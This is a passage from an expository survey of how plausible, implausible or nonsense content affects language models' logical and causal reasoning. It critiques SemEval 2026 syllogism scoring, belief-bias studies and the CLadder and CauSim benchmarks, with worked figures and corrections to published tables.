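The standard error formula treats every item as independent, which is wrong when several questions share a document, because a model that misunderstands the document may get them all wrong. *MemoReason* has 12 questions for each of 100 documents and ten fictitious variants of each document, so its 12,000 test items are not independent. It therefore uses a bootstrap that draws whole documents. A program picks 100 documents at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the gap. It does this many times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

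### The SemEval combined score

Competitions need a single number to rank their entrants. SemEval, a long-running series of contests in language processing, included the 2026 competition on syllogisms, in which systems judged whether arguments were valid, regardless of plausibility. Its score starts from the accuracy, in per cent, on four groups of arguments:

- VP: valid and plausible
- VI: valid and implausible
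- NP: not valid but plausible
- NI: not valid and implausible

From these come two effects and their average:

cross-plausibility effect = (|VP − VI| + |NP − NI|) / 2

intra-plausibility effect = (|VP − NP| + |VI − NI|) / 2

content effect = (cross-plausibility effect + intra-plausibility effect) / 2

The first effect compares plausible with implausible arguments of the same validity. The second compares valid with invalid arguments of the same plausibility, and so picks up a preference for answering "valid" or "invalid". The combined score is

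accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the recall-or-infer system with r = 0.6, the four accuracies are 100, 60, 60 and 100. Both effects are 40, so the content effect is 40 too. The overall accuracy is 80%, and the combined score is 80/(1 + ln 41), or about 17.

Comparing plausible and implausible arguments within each level of validity prevents the cancellation that hid this system's reliance on memory earlier. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used an older version of the measure that did not prevent it. That version defined the cross-plausibility effect as the difference in overall accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments, which is zero for this system.

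They also divided accuracy directly by the content effect, and SemEval's website at first described its ranking as the same kind of ratio. This ratio is undefined for a perfect system, whose content effect is zero, and becomes very large for a nearly perfect one. When Valentino and colleagues altered the internal activity of one model, its accuracy rose only from 88.85% to 89.90%, but its content effect fell from 5.39 to 0.96, so the ratio rose from 16 to 94.

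The logarithm reduces this somewhat, but the score is still very sensitive when the content effect is near zero. Suppose each group has 48 arguments and a system makes a single mistake. Accuracy in one group falls to 97.9%, the content effect is 1.04 and the combined score drops from 100 to 58, even though one wrong answer can hardly show that plausibility influenced the system's answers. Shaikh and colleagues report almost exactly these figures for one version of their system.

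Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out how large a content effect chance alone would produce. Their imaginary system has the same true accuracy p in all four groups, with N arguments in each, so it has no content effect at all. Its measured accuracies will still differ a little from group to group. Because the formula uses absolute values, these random differences cannot cancel, and the expected content effect is approximately

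200 √(p(1 − p) / (πN))

For a system that is right 98% of the time, with about 48 arguments per group as in the English test, this comes to 2.3, which is enough to reduce its combined score to less than half the maximum. Kartáč and colleagues then simulated many such unbiased systems and compared them with the teams' submissions for that test. Only four submissions had a content effect significantly larger than chance would explain. Their own system scored 39, and resampling the test items gave a 95% confidence interval from 27 to 43.

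The formula can also give the worse system a higher score. A system that guesses at random has no content effect, so on a very large test its score would approach 50. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of only 45.74 for a Gemini model that judged the English arguments directly, with an accuracy of 98.43% and a content effect of 2.13.

A method can have a large content effect even if what the arguments are about has little influence on its answers. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* includes results for a method in which a language model translates each argument into logical notation and a separate program checks its validity. The method was right on 50.5% of valid plausible arguments and 53.9% of valid implausible ones, but on 98.0% and 97.2% of the corresponding invalid ones. Its cross-plausibility effect was therefore only 2.1, while its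 intra-plausibility effect was 45.4. Mistranslated arguments usually came out invalid whether or not the originals were valid, so the method answered "invalid" too often regardless of subject and had a content effect of 26. Publishing the two effects separately, or preferably the four accuracies, would prevent readers from mistaking this bias for an influence of content.

### Readiness to say yes

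Plausibility can also change how readily a system answers "valid" without changing how well it tells valid arguments from invalid ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use in research on perception and memory, measures these two effects separately. As *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* explains, the theory assumes that each item produces evidence of some strength, and that a person says yes if that strength exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the difference in average strength between the two kinds of item, here valid and invalid arguments. Response bias is where the person puts the threshold.

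Suppose the strength of valid arguments averages 2 and that of invalid arguments 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. For unbelievable conclusions, a system sets its threshold at 1. It accepts 84% of valid arguments and 16% of invalid ones, so with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 84%. For believable conclusions, it lowers the threshold to 0 and accepts 98% of valid arguments but also 50% of invalid ones, so its accuracy falls to 74%. On the recall-or-infer model, this 10-point gap would look like a failure to infer some of the answers, even though the system's sensitivity is the same in both cases and only its threshold has changed.

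Psychologists have argued over whether a shift in the threshold for accepting an argument explains belief bias in people. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes how an earlier study by Dube and colleagues challenged all the existing theories of the bias. The earlier study suggested that belief might only appear to affect people's ability to tell valid from invalid syllogisms, because of the statistical models that researchers had used. The same doubt applies to language models whenever a paper gives only accuracies. To check for a shift in threshold, a reader needs to know how often the model accepted valid and invalid arguments, separately for believable and unbelievable conclusions.

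## Logical arguments with unbelievable or meaningless content

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, published acceptance rates of this kind for both people and language models. The paper is the final version of their 2022 preprint. The models might have seen psychology's classic problems in training, so the researchers wrote new ones for three tasks:

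- Comparisons, like the item about puddles and seas, with two possible endings. Each version has 78 questions. A nonsense one begins "If vuffs are smaller than feps".
- Syllogisms, in groups of four about the same three things, such as reptiles, animals and flowers. Each group combines valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions.
- Card problems, known as the Wason selection task, in which the solver decides which cards to turn over to check a rule.

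Each of 625 people in the UK answered one question from every task in 2023, and a second group of 360 supplied more answers to the card problems. The five language models were Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 (the larger PaLM 2 with extra training in following instructions) and GPT-3.5. In the main experiments, the models answered directly, without writing out any steps.

People and models were nearly perfect on the comparisons, and the researchers found no significant difference between sensible and anti-sense versions. The syllogisms were harder, and belief strongly influenced the answers. The accuracies in this table are calculated from regressions in the appendix to Lampinen and colleagues' preprint.

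| Model | Logic and belief agree | Conflict items | Gap | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% | 31 points | 0.19 |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% | 58 points | 0.13 |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% | 42 points | 0.42 |

The last column applies the recall-or-infer model. If memory is right on a share m of the items where logic and belief agree, and wrong on the same share of conflict items, the two accuracies are r + (1 − r)m and r + (1 − r)(1 − m). They add up to 1 + r, so r is their sum minus 1. Flan-PaLM 2 has a larger gap than Chinchilla, but it seems to have inferred more than twice as many of its answers. Its memory was simply more reliable, which helped on one kind of item and hurt on the other. (Each accuracy rests on only 48 items, so these estimates are rough.)

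People and models both tended to accept a believable conclusion whether or not it followed. Logical validity had more effect on the answers of people and the three stronger models when the conclusion was unbelievable, as it had for the Plymouth students. Chinchilla and PaLM 2-M were more likely to accept any believable conclusion, but validity did not affect their answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable.

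Part of the effect of believability may come from how readily a model answers "valid". Chinchilla and GPT-3.5 called almost all the nonsense syllogisms valid, which gives a score of about 50% however well a model can reason. In a separate test, Chinchilla had to pick the valid conclusion from a list of all possible conclusions. It did far better than chance, and believability mattered much less. People are also less biased when they choose between two arguments than when they judge a single one.

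### Cards and rules

In the original card problem, every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D has a 3 on the back. To test the rule, people must turn over D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break it. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards are "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

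Lampinen and colleagues wrote 12 realistic rules and 12 arbitrary ones, such as "if the cards have a plural word then they must have a positive emotion". Participants had to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed 17% of the time. The slowest 15% of people, who took more than 80 seconds, were right on about 38% of realistic rules and 16% of arbitrary ones. The others were right on about 12% and 8%, which is below chance, because they tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions. A bonus of 50 pence for a right answer made no clear difference.

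The models generally outperformed the people and, like the people, did better on realistic rules. They also made different mistakes, such as more often choosing a card to which the rule did not apply, like the F in the original problem.

Two further sets of rules tested strange content separately from content that contradicts expectations. One set shuffled the halves of realistic rules, giving "if they are doctors, then they must have a parachute". The other contradicted expectations, for example by requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit instead of a parachute. Strangeness alone did little harm. Models scored well above chance on the shuffled rules, and the PaLM 2 models did even better on them than on the realistic ones. Contradicting expectations did a lot of harm, and performance on those rules was generally close to chance.

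Results on the nonsense rules are harder to interpret because these rules changed the task as well as the content. An arbitrary rule about plural words requires the model to notice that "crises" is plural. One nonsense rule is that cards with less gluff have more caft, and the cards are labeled "more gluff" or "less gluff", so the model doesn't have to work out anything about the words. This difference may explain why some models scored higher on the nonsense rules than on the arbitrary ones.

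### Why people and models might share the bias

Syllogisms that people often got wrong were also harder for the models, even among items with the same validity and believability. On comparisons and syllogisms, models were less confident about the items that people took longer to answer.

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the bias toward believable content. Models may have learned human errors from their training text, or they may have developed the bias for the same reason people do, because most of what they encounter is believable and expecting believable things usually leads to the right answer. Testing which explanation is correct would require training models on text with the human errors removed, which the study did not do.

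However, the bias depended on how the model was prompted. A strong model became fairly accurate on arbitrary and nonsense card problems when the prompt asked for a chain of thought.

### Family relations without their names

Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, drew a more sweeping conclusion from experiments with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their main dataset describes invented families of 26 people. Each comes with about 35 basic facts about who is whose parent and who is male or female, and with rules that define 28 further relations. One rule is

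sisterOf(x, y) ∧ motherOf(y, z) → auntOf(x, z)

which means that the sister of someone's mother is that person's aunt. In the deduction task, the model judges whether a statement such as "Lisa is Bob's aunt" is true. In the induction task, it receives the facts and has to produce the rule.

The nonsense version replaces the relation names with r1, r2 and so on. The anti-sense version shuffles the names. For example, if "parent" becomes "brother", "female" becomes "male" and "mother" becomes "sister", the rule that a female parent is a mother becomes the rule that a male brother is a sister. Another condition keeps the original names but removes the rules from the deduction task and the facts from the induction task.

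| Version | ChatGPT, deduction | GPT-4, deduction | ChatGPT, induction | GPT-4, induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 71.8% | 90.0% | 25.0% | 53.6% |
| Sensible, rules or facts removed | 70.1% | 90.4% | 7.1% | 35.7% |
| Nonsense | 53.7% | 67.6% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| Anti-sense | 48.9% | 73.4% | 7.1% | 17.8% |
| Guessing | 50.1% | 50.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Tang and colleagues concluded that the models rely mostly on the learned meanings of words and do not carry out formal reasoning. In their view, associations between words form a superficial chain that looks like logic. ChatGPT's results fit this view well, since it barely did better than guessing at deduction when the names had no meaning.

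GPT-4 fits less well. It scored 67.6% on the nonsense version, which cannot come from knowing what "r7" means and corresponds to an r of about 0.35 in the recall-or-infer model. Tang and colleagues write that models did worse on the anti-sense version than on the nonsense one. In deduction this is true of ChatGPT but not of GPT-4, which scored nearly six points higher on the anti-sense version. In induction, ChatGPT scored the same on both and GPT-4 scored lower on the anti-sense version. However, every induction figure in the table corresponds to a whole number out of 28, so GPT-4's difference is probably a single rule.

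Not all the anti-sense statements are conflict items. Half of the statements in the deduction task are false, and the researchers made these by replacing a person in a true statement with a random one. A model that took "sister" in its ordinary sense would probably reject most statements, true and false, and so score about 50% instead of 0%. ChatGPT's 48.9% looks like this failure. GPT-4's 73.4% suggests that it often followed the shuffled definitions.

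GPT-4 did no worse without the rules, but it still had to infer the answers from the premises. This result is therefore weaker evidence for the semantic account than it first seems, even though it may look like the best evidence available. A program had just invented the family, so no training text could have stated that Lisa is Bob's aunt. GPT-4 could remember what an aunt is, but it had to find that Lisa is Alice's sister and Alice is Bob's mother, and then combine the two.

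This also explains why the nonsense version is harder even for a system that reasons, although the formal structure is the same. A model can ignore the list of rules when they use ordinary names, because it has already learned them, but with symbols it must find the right rule in the list and keep track of what each symbol means before it can apply the rule. The wording also differed, because Tang and colleagues put each version in whichever form gave better results, usually plain English for the sensible version and logical notation for the nonsense one.

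Their second dataset, ProofWriter, helps separate these possibilities. Its rules concern things nobody could know in advance, such as whether a bear likes squirrels or a cow needs dogs. When ChatGPT answered directly, replacing the animals and adjectives with codes such as "e4" made almost no difference. On the easiest problems, it scored 69.0% with the words and 69.1% with the codes. When asked to write out its steps, it did better with the codes. Symbols were evidently not an obstacle in themselves, at least when verbs such as "likes" and "needs" remained. The models lost accuracy on the family problems because the original names had supplied useful definitions.

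GPT-4 used stored definitions where it could, but it also followed unfamiliar ones, though less reliably. The title's contrast between semantic and symbolic reasoners is therefore too sharp for this model. Its results still show a weakness, since a simple logic program got every deduction right in both versions.

### Obligation, permission and certainty

Researchers later tested whether the same effects appear in arguments that don't depend on "all" and "some". *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tests inferences about what people must or may do, matched with inferences about what is certain or possible. One inference of the first kind is that if something is not permitted, it is not obligatory.

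The benchmark has 640 normative and 480 epistemic problems with one premise, and 480 of each type with two premises. Epistemic problems concern knowledge and certainty. Every problem comes in three versions: sensible, anti-sense and nonsense. For example, a sensible premise is that it is not obligatory to eat breakfast, an anti-sense premise is that it is not obligatory to care for your children, and a nonsense premise is that it is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet. The table gives percentage accuracy on the normative problems for models that answered without examples or written steps.

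| Model | One premise: sensible | Anti-sense | Nonsense | Two premises: sensible | Anti-sense | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 72 | 87 | 83 | 79 | 73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84 | 79 | 81 | 75 | 66 | 68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86 | 76 | 75 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79 | 73 | 60 | 61 | 67 | 41 |
| Phi-4 | 88 | 76 | 84 | 79 | 69 | 79 |

The paper describes Phi-4 as an exception that did best on one-premise problems with anti-sense content. This is almost certainly a misprint that swapped its scores for sensible and anti-sense content, and the table above corrects it. The other models' published percentages are only possible if there were 200 sensible items and 220 of each other kind. Of these two totals, Phi-4's 88.0% gives a whole number of items only with 200, and its 75.91% only with 220. Swapping the two scores back also makes the total match the model's overall accuracy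 of 82.5%.

All five models did better on sensible than on anti-sense problems with one premise. For GPT-4o mini and Phi-4, the nonsense score is about halfway between the sensible and anti-sense scores, as the recall-or-infer model predicts for conflict items, and GPT-4o's is a little above halfway. The two Llama models scored lower on nonsense than the recall-or-infer model predicts, probably because the invented words themselves gave them trouble.

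Some of GPT-4o's 22-point gap may be unrelated to belief. The 20 missing sensible items all come from patterns where the expected answer is "invalid", and GPT-4o does very poorly on some of these. One of these goes from a duty to post a letter to a duty to post it or burn it. This step is valid in standard logic for obligations, but the answer key marks it invalid, in line with ordinary intuition. If all 20 missing items belonged to a pattern that GPT-4o always got wrong, their absence would account for about 7 of the 22 points.

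The answer key is also debatable elsewhere. One premise is that people must look after their health. According to the key, it follows that they "can choose to" do so, since whatever is obligatory is permitted. GPT-4o rejected this inference because "can choose" suggests that the matter is optional, and many people would agree. Giving GPT-4o one solved example of each pattern raised its accuracy on the one-premise normative problems from 84% to 97%, while asking it to write out its steps raised it only to 85%. Apparently much of its difficulty was in identifying the intended reading.

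Results are less consistent for arguments with two premises. Llama 3.3 70B showed no content effect, and the 8B model did better on anti-sense than on sensible problems. The 8B model scored 41% on nonsense, which is worse than guessing, so it was probably misreading some problems consistently. Ozeki and colleagues found that negation caused much of the difficulty in these arguments. The models did well on patterns without "not" and worse on patterns with it, whether the pattern was valid or invalid.

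### The SemEval competition

The 960 training arguments in the 2026 SemEval competition are split almost evenly by validity and believability: 240 are valid and believable, 240 valid and unbelievable, 234 invalid and believable, and 246 invalid and unbelievable. In one, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. The organisers also varied the wording, for example by replacing "fish" with "aquatic creatures known as fish". Other parts of the competition added irrelevant premises or used up to 12 languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

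The best systems did not rely on a language model to judge validity. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) achieved a perfect score on the English arguments by extracting each argument's form and looking it up in a table. Muhamad and colleagues did the same with Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model. The table can be complete because syllogisms have few possible forms. Each of the three statements is one of four types ("all", "no", "some" or "some … not"), and the category that links the premises can be positioned in four ways. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 forms, of which 24 are valid if every category has at least one member.

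Muhamad and colleagues' program uses Gemini to replace an argument's terms with A, B and C, much as a researcher would to make a nonsense version. Ordinary code then identifies the argument's form. Kartáč and colleagues used a more general method, in which Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, translated each statement into logical notation and a theorem prover checked whether the conclusion followed. Their system came 19th out of 35 on the English arguments.

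Some teams trained the language model itself to judge validity. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on arguments whose real terms they had replaced with placeholders. It reached an accuracy of 96.34% and a content effect of 2.15. The small models in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), trained on a mixture of English and logical notation, did less well, with a best combined score of 27.80 against 44.86 for Li and colleagues. Fine-tuning on one kind of argument does not show how a model reached its answers. There are only 24 valid forms, so the model could learn to recognise them all without being able to judge any other kind of argument.

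### What a logic prover shows about the model

A prover or lookup table cannot be biased by belief, because it never receives the meanings of the words. If a system that pairs one with a language model does well, the model must have identified the form of most arguments correctly, even when their content was absurd. Identifying the form is part of reasoning, but the result does not show that the model would have judged the arguments correctly on its own.

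Kartáč and colleagues measured the difference on 500 training arguments, using the same 4-billion-parameter model throughout.

| Method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model translates, prover decides | 95.8% | 2.3 |
| Model judges the English argument | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Model translates, then judges the formulas itself | 79.2% | 20.2 |

The last row shows that the model judged formulas less accurately than the original sentences. This is surprising if its difficulty was in recognizing the logical structure of the English, since formulas should have made that structure plain. One reason may be that the notation still revealed the content of the argument through expressions such as "electronicdevice(x)". Translating the arguments was easier for this model than deciding what followed from them.

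For other systems, the translation was the weak point. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, the logic solver alone did badly because the language model mistranslated so many valid arguments. For example, a premise that there are no humans who are not made of glass means that all humans are made of glass, but the model appears to have translated it as saying that no humans are made of glass.

Content could also affect this stage, and an example printed in Muhamad and colleagues' paper shows how it might. The original premises are that some housecats enjoy chasing mice and that any animal that enjoys chasing mice is a feline. The supposed translation says that all felines are animals and all cats are animals, and concludes that all cats are felines. All three statements are true, but neither of the original premises is among them, and the original conclusion, that all cats are animals,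 has become a premise. This may be only an editing mistake, since the system scored perfectly on the test. Still, a model that replaced premises with statements it treated as true would produce the same output, and the lookup table would not detect the change.

FregeLogic's full version combines the two approaches. Five combinations of models and prompts vote, and the solver decides only when the vote is three to two, which happened for 76 of the 960 arguments. The solver overruled the majority 30 times, correctly in 19 cases and wrongly in 11, and accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%. The paper's explanation is that close votes signal errors caused by believability, which the solver can correct, but the accuracies it reports for the four groups suggest a different explanation.

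| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote only | 95.9% | 96.0% | 90.2% | 91.9% |
| Vote with solver | 95.6% | 93.8% | 94.5% | 93.5% |

Before the solver intervened, believability made a difference of only 0.1 points for valid arguments and 1.7 for invalid ones. Afterwards the differences were 1.8 and 1.0, slightly larger on average. But the gap between valid and invalid arguments shrank, because the voters labelled arguments "valid" a little too often and the solver offset this by labelling them "invalid" too often. The official content effect fell because it counts this gap as well as the differences due to believability.

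### Content effects in newer models

The vote-only row is evidence that belief affects newer models less. The votes came from two Llama 4 models and Qwen3 32B, all released in 2025. Averaged over the groups, the vote was right on 93.9% of arguments where logic and belief agreed and 93.1% of those where they conflicted. That gap is less than one point, compared with 31 to 58 points for the three models from 2022 and 2023 in the first table. The comparison is inexact because the arguments differ and FregeLogic chose its five voters partly for their low content effects on other items, but these factors could hardly explain so large a difference.

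When Gemini 3 Flash judged the English test arguments without a lookup table, its content effect of 2.13 was no larger than Kartáč and colleagues' formula predicts from chance alone. Muhamad and colleagues did notice two errors in which the model accepted a plausible conclusion that did not follow. They attribute two other errors to phrases such as "a number of", and report that the errors changed when they reran the test.

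Small reasoning models probably still show the effect. Qwen3 4B has a content effect of 14.7, well above the roughly 3.7 expected from an unbiased system with the same accuracy on 500 arguments. Part of the 14.7 could come from a general preference for one answer, which cannot be ruled out because Kartáč and colleagues do not publish the model's accuracy for each group.

In FregeLogic's comparison of prompts, writing out steps did not always help. One Llama 4 model's content effect rose from 3.8 to 10.1 when its worked examples included written reasoning. The rise is weak evidence that the written reasoning did harm, because each figure comes from only 200 arguments. On a set of that size, an unbiased system with 85% accuracy would have an expected content effect of 5.7.

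On current evidence, the large content effects seen in 2022 and 2023 do not persist in stronger models on ordinary syllogisms, though smaller effects might. The English test set has 191 arguments, about half of them conflict items. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the margin of error on the accuracy gap between conflict items and the rest is about 4 points either way, so a true gap of 2 or 3 points could easily go undetected.

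Mistakes in the answer key set a further limit. Kartáč and colleagues examined the 21 training arguments on which their system had disagreed with the key and found that the key was wrong on ten. One of these arguments says that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and concludes that there are no birds that are not flightless. The conclusion follows, but the key calls the argument invalid. Another nine disagreements reflected differences between modern logic and Aristotle's. Three of these arguments were valid in modern logic but did not have the strict structure of a syllogism. The other six depended on how to read certain phrases, mostly ones such as "it is not true that any flower is a plant", which can mean that no flower is a plant or only that some are not. The system was clearly wrong on the remaining two.

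## Causal questions with implausible or invented variables

Models can rely on memorized facts even more in causal questions than in syllogisms. For example, training text often states that smoking harms health, so a model can give that answer without using the probabilities in the question.

Researchers often sort causal questions into the three rungs of what Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie call the ladder of causation. Associational questions are about what people observe, such as how common lung cancer is among smokers. Interventional questions are about the effect of changing something, such as getting people to stop smoking. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a smoker with lung cancer would have developed it had they never smoked.

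In one interventional question with made-up numbers, mining affects both smoking and lung disease, and smoking also affects lung disease. Does smoking increase the chance of lung disease?

| Group | Share of population | Share who smoke | Disease among non-smokers | Disease among smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not miners | 75% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Miners | 25% | 20% | 50% | 60% |

Write X for smoking, Y for disease and Z for mining. The notation do(X = 1) means that everyone is made to smoke, whatever they would have chosen. The chance of disease is then an average over the two groups, weighted by their size:

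P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.20

Smoking therefore raises the risk by 10 percentage points, and the answer is yes. Simply comparing smokers with non-smokers gives the opposite answer, because 23% of smokers have the disease and 33% of non-smokers do. Most of the non-smokers with the disease are miners.

In the nonsense version, blen affects tovi and nask, tovi also affects nask, and the numbers are the same. The answer to "Does tovi increase the chance of nask?" is still yes. Comparing the raw rates gives the wrong answer in both versions, but a model can recall the right answer only in the sensible version.

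Changing only the numbers can also create a conflict item. If the last two columns of the table were swapped, smoking would protect people from lung disease, and the remembered answer would be wrong.

### Thirteen models on CLadder

Shrestha and colleagues drew 1,000 sensible questions from CLadder. The public dataset has anti-sense and nonsense counterparts for only some of these, so they had GPT-4o write new ones and checked them all by hand. The table gives the accuracy, without special prompting, of six of the 13 models they tested.

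| Model | Sensible | Anti-sense | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 55.3% | 52.9% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 82.4% | 79.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 84.2% | 82.8% |
| o3-mini | 86.3% | 86.9% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.1% | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| Average of all 13 | 77.3% | 75.9% | 74.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B scored 11 points lower on the nonsense version than on the sensible one. Scores for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 hardly changed. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that causal reasoning about unfamiliar variables may emerge as models get larger.

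The type of question mattered much more than the words, as the averages for all 13 models show.

| Rung | Questions | Sensible | Anti-sense | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 405 | 84.4% | 81.2% | 80.3% |
| Intervention | 197 | 83.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| Counterfactual | 398 | 66.8% | 66.3% | 64.1% |

(The paper's appendix gives the last two question counts the other way round, but only this order reproduces the overall averages.)

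Models scored 1.7 points lower on nonsense questions than on anti-sense questions, which Shrestha and colleagues attribute to the familiar nouns in the anti-sense versions. That is plausible. Memorized knowledge is no more useful for a question about smoking and ice cream sales than for one about two invented words, so the difference probably reflects trouble with strings like "xacx".

Yu and Zhou found a larger effect on interventional questions when they replaced the names with symbols such as X₁. Accuracy fell in all five models, by 7.6 points on average, but it fell much less on associational and counterfactual questions. They attribute the small drop on counterfactual questions to the questions' structure, which they think supplies most of the information needed for the answer, whatever the variables are called. A simpler explanation is that the models had little accuracy to lose. With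 the original names, four of the five, all small, scored only 54% to 57% on counterfactual questions and about 50%, no better than guessing, on associational ones.

Changing the problem itself can lower accuracy more than renaming its variables. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) used a program to create variants of CLadder questions, and accuracy fell by about 20% on the harder variants, such as those that add a counterfactual supposition.

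### Sensible words with surprising numbers

The small gaps for strong models are weaker evidence against recall than they seem, because the sensible part of CLadder includes questions whose numbers contradict common knowledge. In one example that Shrestha and colleagues print, the probability of high infant mortality is 88% with nonsmoking mothers and 64% with smoking mothers. The task is to decide whether infants of smoking mothers would have been less at risk if their mothers had not smoked. The correct answer based on these numbers is no, but anyone relying on memory would answer yes.

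If memory gives the right answer to only half of the sensible questions, the recall-or-infer model predicts an accuracy of r + (1 − r)/2 on them, the same as on nonsense questions. A system could therefore answer many questions from memory and still show no gap in accuracy between the two sets. To detect this, a researcher would have to compare accuracy between sensible questions whose numbers agree with common knowledge and those whose numbers don't. Shrestha and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

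Researchers read 100 wrong answers each from GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o had given an intuitive answer instead of calculating in 23 cases, and GPT-4o mini in 40. GPT-4o more often misread the question (42 cases) or used the wrong formula (27). Intuitive answers do not necessarily come from memory, but these counts suggest that most of GPT-4o's errors had other causes.

### Prompts and programs

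Shrestha and colleagues also tried several prompting methods on GPT-4o.

| Method | Sensible | Anti-sense | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 84.3% | 82.4% | 79.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 85.3% | 83.7% | 80.7% |
| Six prescribed causal steps | 81.1% | 80.2% | 77.4% |
| Majority vote of ten six-step answers | 83.5% | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| Six steps, with the best of several attempts kept at key steps | 87.5% | 86.5% | 85.3% |
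| Code for a causal inference library | 92.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |

In the last method, GPT-4o writes a program, a computer runs it, and GPT-4o uses the result to answer. The gain came almost entirely from counterfactual questions, where accuracy rose from 70% to 93% on the sensible version and from 64% to 87% on the nonsense one. GPT-4o evidently had more trouble doing these calculations than setting them up.

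As with the logic provers, any effect of the words must arise when GPT-4o writes the program or interprets its output. These steps may account for the remaining gap of about 3 points between sensible and nonsense questions, though the gap is small enough to be partly chance.

### Random characters and longer deductions

Roy, Elamparithy M and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, compared encoder and decoder language models. An encoder's representation of each word can draw on the whole input, while a decoder's can draw only on what came before. The researchers expected encoders to combine scattered premises more reliably.

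Roy and colleagues' problems are logical deductions, which they regard as the basis of causal reasoning. Despite the paper's title, the problems contain no causal graphs or probabilities. One problem states that Batman is kind and generous, that anyone kind and generous is helpful, and that anyone helpful is friendly, then asks whether Batman is friendly. The depth of a problem is the number of rules needed to reach the answer, which is two in this example. The nonsense version uses strings such as "a#d}" as adjectives. Roy and colleagues generated the two versions separately, so the problems are not matched pairs.

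GPT-5 scored almost 100% on both versions at every depth. The table shows three other models. BERT is a small encoder from 2018 that Roy and colleagues fine-tuned on 40,000 problems with ordinary words and depths up to 7. The other two had no such training.

| Depth | Claude Opus 4.1: words | Random characters | GPT-4.1: words | Random characters | BERT: words | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
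| 0 | 100% | 45% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| 1 | 99% | 73% | 94% | 93% | 65% | 68% |
| 4 | 93% | 70% | 51% | 66% | 78% | 60% |
| 7 | 91% | 66% | 53% | 56% | 73% | 52% |
| 11 | 91% | 60% | 49% | 55% | 53% | 52% |

Claude's overall accuracy fell from 93% to 65%, but this drop may not reflect a strong dependence on familiar words. Its worst result was at depth 0, where the statement to check is already among the facts and the answer is always "true". A model that handles depth 4 should not fail at this.

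The scoring is a more likely explanation. Roy and colleagues recorded failed calls to a model as 0, which is also the label for "false". With random characters, Claude got 45% of the true statements right and 90% of the false ones. If 54% of the calls failed and Claude did as well on the rest as it had with ordinary words, it would score 45% on true statements and 94% on false ones, close to the actual figures. This is only an inference, because the paper does not report how many of Claude's calls failed, but the 28-point drop should not count as evidence of recall until someone has checked that number.

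GPT-4.1 did no worse with random characters, but it was close to guessing on long deductions in both versions, so its steady score is little evidence of whether it can reason from structure.

Much of what four fine-tuned models learned from ordinary words did not carry over to random strings. BERT, an encoder, fell from 71% to 61%, and Qwen3-1.7B, a decoder, fell from 73% to 53%. Roy and colleagues take results like these as support for encoders. However, BART and Flan-T5, which combine an encoder with a decoder, fell by 19 and 22 points, to about the same level as Qwen3. The models also differ in size and pre-training, so BERT's smaller drop may have little to do with its design.

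### From nonsense to medicine

In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) trained models on causal systems with meaningless variable names and tested them on medical ones.

Each system is a short computer program that computes every variable from its causes and a hidden input. To find the effect of an intervention, the researchers fix one variable and run the program again. For a counterfactual, they first work out which hidden inputs could have produced the observed values, then change the variable and rerun the program with those inputs. The programs therefore provide exact answers without anyone having to write them by hand.

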